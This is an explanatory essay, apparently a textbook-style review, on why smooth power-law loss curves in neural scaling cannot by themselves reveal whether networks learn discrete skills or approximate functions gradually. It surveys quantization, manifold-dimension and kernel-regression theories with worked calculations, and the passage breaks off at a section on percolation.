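# Why aggregate power-law loss curves underdetermine the mechanisms producing them

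## Loss curves, power laws and the problem of identifying a mechanism

Neural scaling laws are empirical relations between the resources used to train a neural network and the size of the trained network's errors. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes these values step by step so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples more closely. When researchers increase the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of training steps, the average error usually falls smoothly, following a power law. Developers of large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, use these curves to plan training runs.

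Why loss curves follow power laws is an open question. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list explanations based on the geometry of the data, the way networks pack many features into few dimensions, and power laws already present in the task, but they write, "We still do not know." The explanations differ on what happens inside the network yet all lead to much the same curve, so it is unclear how much anyone can infer from the curve about the process that produced it.

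### What the loss measures

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Cross-entropy loss depends only on p, the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, and equals −ln p, measured in nats. The loss is 0.11 nats when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, 2.30 when p is 0.1, and 3.91 when p is 0.02.

A single token is weak evidence about a model, so researchers average. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, write the ideal quantity as an expected loss, or risk:

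R(h) = ∫ L(y, h(x)) dP(x, y)

Here h is the trained model, x an input, y the correct answer, L the loss on that one case, and P the distribution that generates the test cases. In practice, researchers use a finite sample in place of P. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, for example, Liu and Gore (2026) evaluated eight public language models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 4,800 documents from a corpus outside the training set. For each saved stage of training, the aggregate loss combines the losses on the documents' roughly two million tokens into one number.

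Averaging the loss over even four tokens discards information. The four probabilities above include one near 1 and one near 0, and their mean loss is 1.75 nats. A model that gave each token a probability of about 0.17 would have the same mean loss.

No model can bring the aggregate loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If two continuations are equally likely, the best possible forecast gives each a probability of 0.5, and its loss is 0.69 nats whichever one occurs. This minimum is the irreducible loss, and any loss above it is the reducible loss.

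### The power law and its exponent

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general treatment of deep learning theory, defines a basic scaling law as a floor plus a power law. With x for the resource, the formula is

L(x) = L∞ + C · x^(−α)

L∞ is the floor, C sets the overall size of the reducible loss, and α is the exponent. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log C − α log x, which is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes.

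With an exponent of 1/3, multiplying the resource by eight halves the reducible loss, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Suppose the floor is 1.7 nats and the reducible loss starts at 1.6 nats.

| Resource x | Reducible loss (nats) | Aggregate loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| 512 | 0.20 | 1.90 |

If the remaining loss falls as x^(-1/3), a thousandfold increase in x would reduce it to a tenth. On an exponential curve, adding a fixed amount to x halves the remaining loss. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, compared the two forms on their own loss curves. For curves in dataset size, the best power-law fits had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than those of the best exponential fits.

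An accurate estimate of the exponent requires a good estimate of the floor. Plotting the right-hand column of the table without subtracting 1.7 gives slopes of about 0.13, 0.08 and 0.05 between successive rows, which are not constant and are all far below 1/3. Barkeshli and colleagues report that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily lower the estimated exponent by more than a factor of two in practice.

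The letter x has three uses, and each has its own exponent. It can stand for the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D, or the number of training steps. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, warns that calling a curve a power law or an exponential means something only once the horizontal axis has a name. The resources also limit one another. In Liu and Gore's formula for well-proportioned models,

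L = L₀ + c_N / N^(1/3) + c_D / D^(1/3)

eight times the data halves only the data term, and the error due to a small model stays where it was. Steps and data are harder to separate, because in most large training runs every step uses fresh text and the two grow together. Computing power is roughly proportional to N times D, so when both grow in step the exponent for compute is only 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much of it.

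Measured exponents are less consistent. The best-known values for data come from Chinchilla, a series of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022. Liu and Gore cite 0.28 from the original analysis and 0.37 from a later replication, and take both as close to 1/3. But halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data with an exponent of 0.28, compared with about six and a half times as much with 0.37. The slope can also change from one range of scale to another, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

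### Heuristics and internal search

The aggregate loss measures how well a network predicts, but not how it arrives at its predictions. Researchers have two rather different explanations for this process.

Some describe a trained network as a large collection of heuristics, narrow learned rules that each work on a limited class of inputs. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* presents the strongest form of this view and defines a heuristic as a local, simple function, such as a lookup or a bit of arithmetic. In a chess-playing network, "recapture the piece you have just lost" would be one. Alternatively, a network might use internal search, a general procedure that generates candidate answers or plans and compares them. A chess network of this kind would work through moves and replies, including in positions unlike any in its training data. The distinction matters in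 practice because a network with only narrow rules should fail wherever none of them applies, while a search procedure might still work there.

Some cases fall in between. *clarifying mesa optimization*, a post about networks that learn to optimize, gives the example of a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move, who probably relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower, explicit search. Heuristics and exact computation may also coexist in a single network. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) allows for this possibility, though it argues for heuristics in one narrow task.

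It would be convenient if a scaling curve could decide between these pictures, because every training run produces loss measurements, whereas taking a large network apart is slow. There are also scientific reasons to try. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, hypothesizes that predictable changes in a network's behavior result from predictable changes in its internal computational structure, and reports preliminary evidence of a connection. In some theories, the exponent also depends on one specific property. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks acquire discrete skills one after another, and in their model the exponent depends on how steeply the skills' frequencies of use fall off. If that theory were the only candidate, we could infer this steepness from a measured exponent.

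The smoothness of the curve is also consistent with either explanation. Loss could fall smoothly because a model accumulates thousands of small rules, or because it has one search procedure that goes a little deeper with every increase in scale.

### When a curve identifies a mechanism

Inferring a mechanism from a loss curve requires the mechanism to be identifiable. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as identifiable when different parameter values always lead to different distributions of the observed data. For loss curves, the definition has to cover the choice of mechanism as well. Each mechanism predicts a curve for given settings, such as the frequencies of the skills or the time each takes to learn. A curve identifies a mechanism if no other mechanism can produce that curve under any settings. When several mechanisms can produce the same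 curve, the curve alone is not enough to determine which one did.

Sometimes the data leave only a model's parameter values undetermined. Preston and colleagues give the example θ₁ · exp(θ₂x + θ₃), in which θ₁ and exp(θ₃) merge into a single factor, so no output data can separate them. The constant C in a power law can have the same problem. If a theory makes C the product of the number of unlearned items and the loss per item, the curve determines only that product.

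Identification fails in principle when two mechanisms predict the same curve at every value of x, so that even unlimited, noise-free data could not distinguish them. It fails in practice when the predictions differ, but by too little to detect given the noise and range of the measurements. Most of the work on this distinction comes from systems biology, where *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) argues that practical identifiability is the more challenging of the two with experimental data.

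Over a limited range, the curve in the table above, which has an exponent of 1/3, can be hard to distinguish from one with an exponent of 0.28, a floor of 1.556 and a C of 1.744. The two curves meet at x = 1 and x = 64, and between those points they are never more than about 0.03 nats apart. An experimenter whose runs scattered by more than that would have trouble choosing between them, even though theories that required the two exponents could describe entirely different networks. At x = 4,096 the curves predict 1.80 and 1.73 nats respectively, so a longer experiment could distinguish them.

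Failure in principle needs another remedy, and a case with only two tasks shows why. Suppose that a test set consists in equal parts of task A and task B, and that the reducible loss on each starts at 1 nat. The average drops to 0.5 after 1,000 training steps and to zero after 4,000. At least three histories fit:

| History | Task | Before step 1,000 | Steps 1,000 to 4,000 | After step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
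| A first, then B | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B first, then A | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both in two stages | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average in every case | | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In two of these histories, the network learns each task all at once. In the other, it learns both tasks halfway and finishes them later. Infinitely many other histories have the same average loss, because any amount can be added to the loss on A and subtracted from the loss on B, as long as neither loss drops below zero. Measuring the average more often or more precisely therefore can't distinguish between these histories.

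Assumptions about the individual task curves can narrow the possible explanations. If the loss on each of two tasks is known to fall exponentially at its own constant rate, the average loss is half of exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t). Preston and colleagues use this sum to show that an observer can recover both rates, and that the only ambiguity left is which task has which rate, because swapping θ₁ and θ₂ gives the same curve. But this result depends on assuming exponential learning, which can't be confirmed from the average because other pairs of task curves have the same average.

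The other solution is to measure a different output, which here would mean recording the loss on A and on B separately. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) makes the general point that more informative data can overcome practical failures of identifiability, but failures in principle remain unless the new data involve a different output. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that in real language models, some tasks improve steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse, even where the aggregate loss follows a smooth power law.

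Existing theories already show the same ambiguity for the exponent in the table. Novikov derives a slope of −1/3 from the environment. His learner masters each situation on first meeting it, and the frequency of situations falls as the 1.5th power of their rank. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), obtain 1/3 for training time without a power law in the data. Their exponent comes from combining cross-entropy loss with softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, when the network has to learn distributions that put most of their weight on a few outcomes. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends this to softmax functions in a network's middle layers and also finds an exponent of 1/3. Physicists use the term universality for similar coincidences, in which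 systems with different microscopic details share the same large-scale exponents.

Novikov concludes that a learning curve does not allow anyone to judge the internal structure of the system that produced it. This is a sound warning against naming a mechanism from the shape of a curve, but the curve still carries some information about mechanisms. In Novikov's own model, the learner produces an exponential curve when all situations are equally frequent, so an observed power law is evidence against the combination of that learner and equally frequent situations.

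The problem is therefore to determine which features of a mechanism survive averaging and which are lost. Suppose we know L(x) over a certain range and to a certain precision, and collect every mechanism, with every choice of settings, that reproduces it. If all of these mechanisms share a feature, that feature has survived averaging and the curve is evidence for it. If they differ on a feature, it is lost, and only another kind of measurement or an added assumption can recover it.

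## How many sudden skill acquisitions add up to a power law

If a task consists of very many separate skills, the average loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns each skill suddenly, because the individual drops come at different times and most are tiny. Whether the average follows a power law depends mainly on how often each skill is needed.

### Two models of discrete learning

The simplest learner of this kind only memorizes. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, considers a stream of items from an infinite list, where item i comes up with probability θᵢ and always has the same label. The learner stores every item it sees together with its label. It makes no error on an item it has seen before and always makes an error on a new one, so its expected error after n examples is the probability that the next item is new:

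E(n) = Σ θᵢ · (1 − θᵢ)^n

Here (1 − θᵢ)^n is the probability that item i was absent from the first n examples, and θᵢ is the probability that it comes next.

The frequencies of the items determine the shape of this curve. If m items are equally common, the error is about e^(−n/m), which is exponential. If the frequencies are Zipfian, falling with rank i as i^(−(1+α)), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). Frequencies that fall exponentially with rank also produce a power law, but its exponent is 1, far steeper than the curves of large networks. Novikov derives a slope of −1/3 from a Zipfian environment with α = 1/2.

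The curve is an average even in this tiny model. In a single run, the error at any moment is either 0 or 1, so estimating an expected error of 1% well at that moment takes many more than 100 runs. Averaging over time within one run also works and leaves the Zipfian exponent unchanged.

Hutter also applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fits the resulting curve reasonably well at first. But the text contains a finite number of distinct words, so the error falls exponentially once the learner has seen nearly all of them. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". The learner never generalizes from one item to another, for example.

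Michaud and colleagues replace the memorized items with quanta, which are skills or pieces of knowledge that a network has either fully learned or not learned at all. They make three assumptions:

- Prediction breaks down into a list of such quanta, and the loss depends only on which ones the network has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
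- The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law, p_k = A · k^(−(1+α)).

In the formula, k is a quantum's rank, p_k is the fraction of tokens on which it helps, and A makes the frequencies add up to 1. Here α describes the frequencies, and the exponent of the loss curve has to be derived from it. The basic model also assumes that each token depends on at most one quantum, and that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it.

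### From frequencies to exponents

Suppose that the loss on a token is b nats before the network learns the relevant quantum and a nats afterwards. Once the network has learned the n most common quanta, all the reducible loss comes from the others:

L(n) − a = (b − a) · Σ_(k>n) p_k ≈ (b − a) · (A/α) · n^(−α)

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of A · k^(−(1+α)) from n to infinity. The tail of a Zipfian distribution is also a power law, so the reducible loss falls as n^(−α).

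The exponent for each resource depends on how n grows with that resource. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for parameters is α.

For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that the network needs a minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D · p_k examples that use quantum k, so the rarest quantum the network can learn is the one for which D · p_n = τ. It follows that n is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The loss falls with the same exponent in training steps if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

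With α = 1/2, the exponent is 1/3 for data and for steps, and 1/2 for parameters. Eight times as much data lets the network learn four times as many quanta, which halves the reducible loss. The model therefore predicts a relation between the exponents for different resources, which measurements of real networks can test.

The assumption of equal loss per quantum noticeably affects the predicted slope. Michaud and colleagues also consider a network that predicts a token from its overall frequency until it learns the relevant quantum. Rare quanta then add more loss while they are missing (−ln p_k nats instead of a constant), and the reducible loss is n^(−α) multiplied by a factor that grows with ln n. They call this a small logarithmic correction. With α = 1/2, however, their formula puts the local slope of loss against training steps at about 0.26 when the network has learned 1,000 quanta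 and 0.29 at a million, while the basic formula gives 0.33. A researcher who measured 0.26 and applied the basic formula would infer that α is 0.36.

### Why the shape of each transition affects only the constant

These derivations assume that each quantum switches from unlearned to learned all at once, but the exponent does not depend on it. Let t be the number of training steps, or examples, and let u = p_k · t measure how much practice the network has had with skill k. Let g(u) be the share of the loss on that skill that remains after this much practice, so that g(0) = 1 and g falls towards zero. The only requirement is that all skills follow the same function g. If an unlearned skill costs 1 nat on the tokens that need it, the reducible loss is

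L(t) = Σ p_k · g(p_k · t)

For large t, an integral over k is a good approximation to the sum. Changing the variable from k to u = A · t · k^(−(1+α)) means that p_k = u/t and k = (A · t/u)^(1/(1+α)). The result is

L(t) ≈ [A^(1/(1+α)) / (1+α)] · t^(−α/(1+α)) · ∫ u^(−1/(1+α)) · g(u) du

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. (Strictly, it stops at u = A · t, the practice on the most common skill, but the difference vanishes as t grows.)

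Time appears only in the factor t^(−α/(1+α)), and g appears only inside the integral, which is a fixed number. The shape of the transition therefore changes the constant but not the exponent, because more training moves the same pattern along the list of skills. For example, with α = 1/2, after eight times as many steps the skill at rank 4,000 has been practiced as much as the skill at rank 1,000 had been before.

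*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) applies this scaling argument to a model in which each skill follows an S-shaped learning curve. It also shows that the exponents stay the same if the curves are exponential instead.

With α = 1/2, the integral is that of u^(−2/3) · g(u), and three different transitions give the following results.

| Transition | Remaining loss g(u) | Integral | Reducible loss at t = 1,000 (nats) | Reducible loss at t = 1,000,000 (nats) |
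|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1 until u = 1, then 0 | 3.00 | 0.105 | 0.0105 |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | 2.68 | 0.094 | 0.0094 |
| S-shaped | 1/(1 + u²) | 3.14 | 0.110 | 0.0110 |

All three rows have an exponent of 1/3. Their constants differ by at most 17%, which doesn't help identify the transition. Nobody knows beforehand how much practice a skill takes, so any of the three shapes can match a given constant. For example, moving the sudden step from u = 1 to u = 0.71 would make its integral 2.68, the same as for exponential learning.

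The exponential row also covers two different learners. In Hutter's model, the learner masters each item from a single example, but that example arrives at a random time. The chance that it has not yet arrived is (1 − θᵢ)^n, or roughly e^(−nθᵢ), so averaging over many runs turns a sudden jump into an exponential. In the linear version of the model by Nam and colleagues, each skill improves gradually along an exponential. With a suitable unit of time, the two learners have the same expected curve at large t, including the constant.

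Some skills may be harder than others at the same frequency. If difficulty is unrelated to frequency, it changes only the constant, but if rarer skills are systematically easier or harder, the exponent changes too. If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to p_k^(−s) instead of 1/p_k, the exponent becomes α/(s(1+α)). A measured exponent of 1/3 then implies α = 0.5 if s is 1, but α = 0.37 if s is 0.81. So even if we were certain that learning is discrete, we couldn't infer the frequencies from the curve without knowing s.

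The result also fails when individual transitions are so slow that the integral diverges. This happens if g(u) falls no faster than u^(−α/(1+α)), which is u^(−1/3) when α = 1/2. For example, if the loss on each skill fell only as u^(−1/4), skills the network had practiced for a long time would eventually account for most of the remaining loss. The aggregate loss would then fall as t^(−1/4), and its exponent would come from the individual learning curves rather than from the skill frequencies.

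### How small the steps become

Even if each skill is learned suddenly, the aggregate curve doesn't look like a staircase once many skills have been learned, because each new one removes only a small share of the reducible loss. After n skills have been learned, the next has a frequency of about A · n^(−(1+α)), while all the unlearned skills together have a frequency of about (A/α) · n^(−α). Dividing the first by the second gives the next skill's share of the reducible loss, about α/n.

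With α = 1/2, this share is 0.05% once the network has learned 1,000 skills, and 0.00005% after a million. Suppose lacking a skill adds 10 nats to the loss on each token that requires it, a little less than the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. After 1,000 skills the reducible loss is about 0.24 nats, and the next skill lowers it by about 0.00012 nats.

The size of the test set is another limit. Under the same assumptions, about one token in 83,000 needs the 1,001st skill, so a test set of two million tokens, roughly the size Liu and Gore used, would contain about 24 of them. The 1,000,001st skill would be needed once in 2.6 billion tokens, so a test set of that size would almost certainly contain no examples of it.

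With few skills, the steps are easy to see. After five skills, learning the sixth removes about 8% of the reducible loss. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) makes this point for networks with two layers of weights, where a sum of discrete learning curves forms a smooth power law only if there are many tasks.

Nam and colleagues give an intuitive derivation of the power law in which the network finishes each skill before it begins the next, but in their model, skills far down the list overlap. The time a skill takes to rise from 5% to 95% of its final strength is a fixed multiple of the time it takes to reach 5%, while the relative gap in time between skill k and the next shrinks as (1+α)/k. With α = 1/2, keeping the thousandth skill separate from the next would require its initial strength to be less than about e^(−3,900) times its final strength.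 Strictly sequential learning is unrealistic for long lists of skills, but the exponent does not depend on that assumption, because the integral above allows any amount of overlap.

More generally, a smooth curve can't count against sudden learning, because any curve that never rises can be approximated by a series of downward steps. For example, 1,400 steps of 0.001 nats can imitate a reducible loss that falls smoothly from 1.6 to 0.2 nats, if each step is placed where the smooth curve has fallen by another 0.001. The two curves then never differ by more than 0.001 nats, and smaller steps would reduce the difference further. The same construction works for an exponential or a straight line.

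The hypothesis that skills are learned in discrete steps fits every non-increasing loss curve, so an aggregate curve alone can't be evidence for or against it. The quantization model makes testable predictions only because it adds assumptions about how the frequencies of quanta fall with rank and how long each quantum takes to learn.

### The multitask sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues tested whether real networks can behave as the model describes by building an artificial task, multitask sparse parity, in which they knew all the skills and their frequencies. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits. Exactly one of them is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network has to solve. The remaining 100 are task bits. For each subtask, the researchers picked three task bits at random, and the correct answer is whether the number of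 ones among those three is odd or even.

Parity is a convenient choice because any two of the three bits carry no information about the answer, so a network that has found only part of the rule does no better than chance. The subtasks are also independent of one another, a simplification not made in hierarchical versions of the task.

The subtasks had Zipfian frequencies with α = 0.4, so the kth most common appeared in proportion to k^(−1.4). The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer and varied its width from 10 to 500 neurons. They also varied the size of the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. To study training time, they followed networks through 200,000 steps, with a fresh batch of 20,000 examples at each step.

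The mean test loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and steps. But the loss on individual subtasks stayed flat and then dropped in a reversed S-shape, at different times for different subtasks. Networks with more neurons or more training data learned more subtasks, roughly from most to least frequent. The results for network size were noisier, perhaps because the random initial parameters influenced which subtasks a small network learned.

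This is good evidence that sudden transitions can produce a smooth power law in an actual neural network, but weaker evidence for the formulas, because several measured exponents differed from the predicted values. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. For data, the measured exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. For parameters, it was below the predicted value of α when α was small and above it when α was large.

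Michaud and colleagues trace the discrepancy in steps to the time needed to learn each subtask, which scaled as p_k^(−0.81) instead of the 1/p_k that the theory assumes. Rare subtasks therefore took less extra time than predicted. But putting s = 0.81 into the formula α/(s(1+α)) raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35, which accounts for less than half of the discrepancy.

The finite number of subtasks may explain much of the rest. With 500 subtasks, the remaining loss is proportional to n^(−0.4) − 500^(−0.4), which falls faster than n^(−0.4). Once the network has learned ten subtasks, the local slope of the loss in n is already 0.51, compared with 0.40 for n^(−0.4). Combined with the measured learning times, this gives a slope of about 0.45 in steps, and a steeper one later in training. The agreement with the measured value depends on which part of the curve one chooses, so it shows that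 the two effects are large enough to matter, but not that they are the whole explanation.

In simulations of their model, Nam and colleagues found that with α = 0.1, even 50,000 skills were too few to give the predicted power law, because in an infinite list of skills, about a third of all uses would fall on those beyond the 50,000th. Correcting for the finite list brought the prediction much closer to the simulated curve.

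Michaud and colleagues suspect that their stopping rule explains why the loss did not scale with data as predicted. They recorded each network when its mean test loss was lowest, and some networks had not yet learned all the subtasks they eventually would. When they also counted the subtasks learned later, the number grew approximately as D^(1/(1+α)), so the theory predicted the number of subtasks learned better than it predicted the loss.

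Later experiments by Nam and colleagues support the assumption about learning times more directly. They trained networks on five parity subtasks, fitted a single constant to a network that learned only one subtask, and used that constant to predict when the others would emerge. The predictions were close, although the networks took longer than predicted to finish learning each subtask because several neurons contributed to it at different speeds. In a separate experiment on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the time each subtask took to reach 5% of its final strength grew as k^(1+α), in inverse proportion to the subtask's frequency.

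That differs from the power of 0.81 in the earlier experiment, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Nam and colleagues timed when learning began on five subtasks, while Michaud and colleagues timed when it was complete on 500.

Both experiments used a task designed around separate skills, so neither can establish that language also consists of separate skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete. They add that, because large language models typically seem to improve gradually, an underlying smooth process might be a simpler explanation of the models' scaling.

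## How gradual approximation gives a power law without separate skills

Suppose a network is learning a function whose output varies continuously with its input, and larger networks fit that function more closely. Each part of the function is then fitted more or less accurately, rather than being either learned or not learned. The average loss can still fall as a power law as the network grows, and in the simplest version of this theory the exponent depends on the number of dimensions in the data.

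### Dividing a surface into smaller cells

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start with a function on a cube that has d dimensions and sides of length 1. A model with N adjustable values can divide the cube into about N cells and fit the function separately in each. Cells of width s number s^(−d), so

s = N^(−1/d)

The crudest model assigns one constant value to each cell. If the function's steepness is limited, its value changes across a cell by an amount proportional to s at most. The squared error then falls as s², or N^(−2/d). A better model fits a sloping plane in each cell, which matches the function's slope as well as its value. Only the curvature is left over, and it causes an error proportional to s². Squaring this error gives

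L(N) ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

The second case is closer to real networks, many of which compute piecewise linear functions because their units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Cross-entropy gives the same exponent as squared error, since the extra loss from a slightly wrong probability grows with the square of the error.

With d = 12, the exponent is 1/3. Eight times as many parameters make each cell about 16% narrower, and 0.84 to the fourth power is 0.5, so the reducible loss halves. Halving the cell width would take 2^12, or 4,096, times as many parameters. Sharma and Kaplan explain the long range of scaling laws by noting that even a huge increase in N changes the resolution only modestly, so there is no reason to expect the loss to change abruptly.

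Real inputs have far more than 12 dimensions. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers. The theory therefore assumes that a network maps its inputs onto a surface with many fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, and defines d as the dimension of that surface.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to data. If D training examples are spread over the surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that interpolates linearly between examples therefore has an exponent of about 4/d for data too. With d = 12, the data and parameter exponents are both 1/3, whereas discrete skills with a data exponent of 1/3 had a parameter exponent of 1/2.

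### Does the dimension match the exponent?

Researchers can estimate the dimension of the surface without a loss curve, which they cannot do for the frequencies of hypothetical skills. Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activity in a network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs. They then compared each input's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, because these distances tend to be almost equal when the dimension is high.

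In their cleanest experiments, they trained networks of many sizes to imitate a random network with 2 to 19 active inputs. They measured the exponent and found that 4 divided by it was close to the measured dimension. Results from small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled photographs, also agreed well with the theory.

Language models fit the prediction less well. Their exponent for parameters was about 0.076, which implies a dimension of 53, but the measured dimension in a version of GPT-2 was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan consider the two compatible because 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, and the loss can fall faster if the function has some simple structure. The 0.076 came from fits without a floor. Chinchilla's exponent for parameters, 0.34, implies a dimension of about 12, which is even further from 90. The lower limit allows this too, so it is a weak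 test of the theory.

The measured dimension does not always determine the exponent. In one experiment, Sharma and Kaplan added a function of three inputs to a function of six others. The measured dimension was roughly that of both parts combined, but the exponent matched the six-input part alone, as they had predicted. An exponent of 1/3 could therefore come from a 12-dimensional surface, or from a 24-dimensional one on which the function splits into two 12-dimensional parts.

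For standard image datasets, Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relation between dimension and exponent. But merging the 100 categories of one dataset into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the images strongly affected scaling. We would expect both results if the exponent depends mainly on the geometry of the inputs, so they give the theory some support even where the factor of 4 fails.

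### The same sum, with variances instead of frequencies

Gradual approximation also has a statistical version, which describes data by the directions in which they vary. The covariance matrix of a dataset records how strongly each pair of input variables varies together. Its eigenvectors are the data's principal directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along direction i. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) computed the eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 and for a collection of Wikipedia articles. In both datasets, the eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank, i^(−(1+α)), over a few orders of magnitude.

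Suppose that the correct output depends equally strongly on every direction, and that a model with N parameters captures the first N directions and misses the rest. Its squared error is then proportional to the missing variance:

L(N) ∝ Σ_(i>N) i^(−(1+α)) ≈ N^(−α)/α

This is the same sum as for discrete skills, with eigenvalues in place of frequencies. With α = 1/3, the model misses about 8% of the variance after 1,000 directions and about 4% after 8,000.

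The sums agree even though a missing skill causes a large error on the few inputs that need it and a missing direction causes a small error on nearly all inputs. Averaging removes this difference, because an error of 1 on one input in a thousand adds as much to the mean as an error of 0.001 on every input.

More data also allow a model to fit more directions. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the average error of kernel regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input and training changes only the weights. Their results also apply to very wide neural networks, which train in nearly the same way if they have suitable starting values. Each new example reduces the error in many directions at once, by a larger percentage where the eigenvalue is larger. Without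 noise, D examples are enough to fit roughly the first D directions, so the exponent for data is also α. In the discrete model, an example helps with only one skill, and the exponent for data is smaller, at α/(1+α).

This difference might seem to offer a test, but regression can produce the smaller exponent too. Many regressions discourage large weights by adding a penalty, r times the squared size of the weights, to the training error. From Bordelon and colleagues' formula, if r stays fixed while D grows large, the share of the error left in direction i is about 1/(1 + λᵢD/r)². The total is then

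L(D) ∝ Σ λᵢ · g(λᵢD/r), with g(u) = 1/(1+u)²

which has the same form as the sum over skills with a gradual transition g. With α = 1/2, the exponents are 1/3 for data and 1/2 for parameters, as in the discrete model.

| Mechanism | Setting | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | Frequencies fall as k^(−3/2) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Surface fitted with linear pieces | 12 dimensions | 1/3 | 1/3 |
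| Regression without a penalty | Eigenvalues fall as i^(−4/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regression with a fixed penalty | Eigenvalues fall as i^(−3/2) | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Even someone who knew the mechanism was regression couldn't infer the eigenvalues from the curve. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(−b) and the directions' contributions to the correct output fall as i^(−a). Without a penalty, Bordelon and colleagues' exponent for data is the smaller of a − 1 and 2b. If a is 4/3, the exponent is 1/3 whether b is 1.2 or 3.

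Gradual fitting can also produce sharp drops in the loss, so a visible drop doesn't prove that the model learned a discrete skill. When many directions have the same eigenvalue, the model learns them together. In one of Bordelon and colleagues' experiments with 20-dimensional inputs, the total error dropped sharply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, the sizes of the first two groups of directions with equal eigenvalues.

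### A power law without learned features

Maloney and colleagues went further and removed representation learning altogether. They drew data from a Gaussian distribution over thousands of hidden variables whose variances fell as i^(−(1+α)). The correct output was a random weighted sum of all the hidden variables. Their model computed N random mixtures of these variables, kept the mixtures fixed, and learned only how much weight to give each one. With a well-chosen penalty, the loss closely followed

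L(N, D) = L₀ · (1/N + 1/D)^α

As in language models, the loss levels off if only one of N and D increases. The power law ends once N or D approaches the number of hidden variables, much as the discrete model's power law ends when the list of skills runs out.

A power law therefore doesn't imply that a network has learned useful features. Maloney and colleagues conclude that "probably feature learning isn't an essential part of scaling laws". This conclusion is about whether a power law appears, not about its exponent. But Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones.

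The cell picture and the eigenvalue picture overlap because, on a smooth surface, later principal directions vary over shorter distances, and fitting them amounts to using smaller cells. Bahri and colleagues point out that if the functions in a kernel regression come from a kernel with t continuous derivatives on a d-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). If they fall no faster, α equals t/d, so t = 4 and d = 12 again give α = 1/3.

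Maloney and colleagues' simulated data show how much this depends on the function being learned. With α = 1, the distance between neighboring points shrank as D^(−1/12), so by this measure the data had 12 dimensions. The 4/d rule suggests an exponent of 1/3, but the loss had an exponent of 1, presumably because a weighted sum is a much simpler function than the rule accounts for.

### When data form one surface or many clusters

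The discrete and gradual accounts may also describe different kinds of data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives both from one model using percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters. In this model, the points are possible inputs on a high-dimensional grid. Two neighboring points are linked if the same function can handle both, which happens with probability p.

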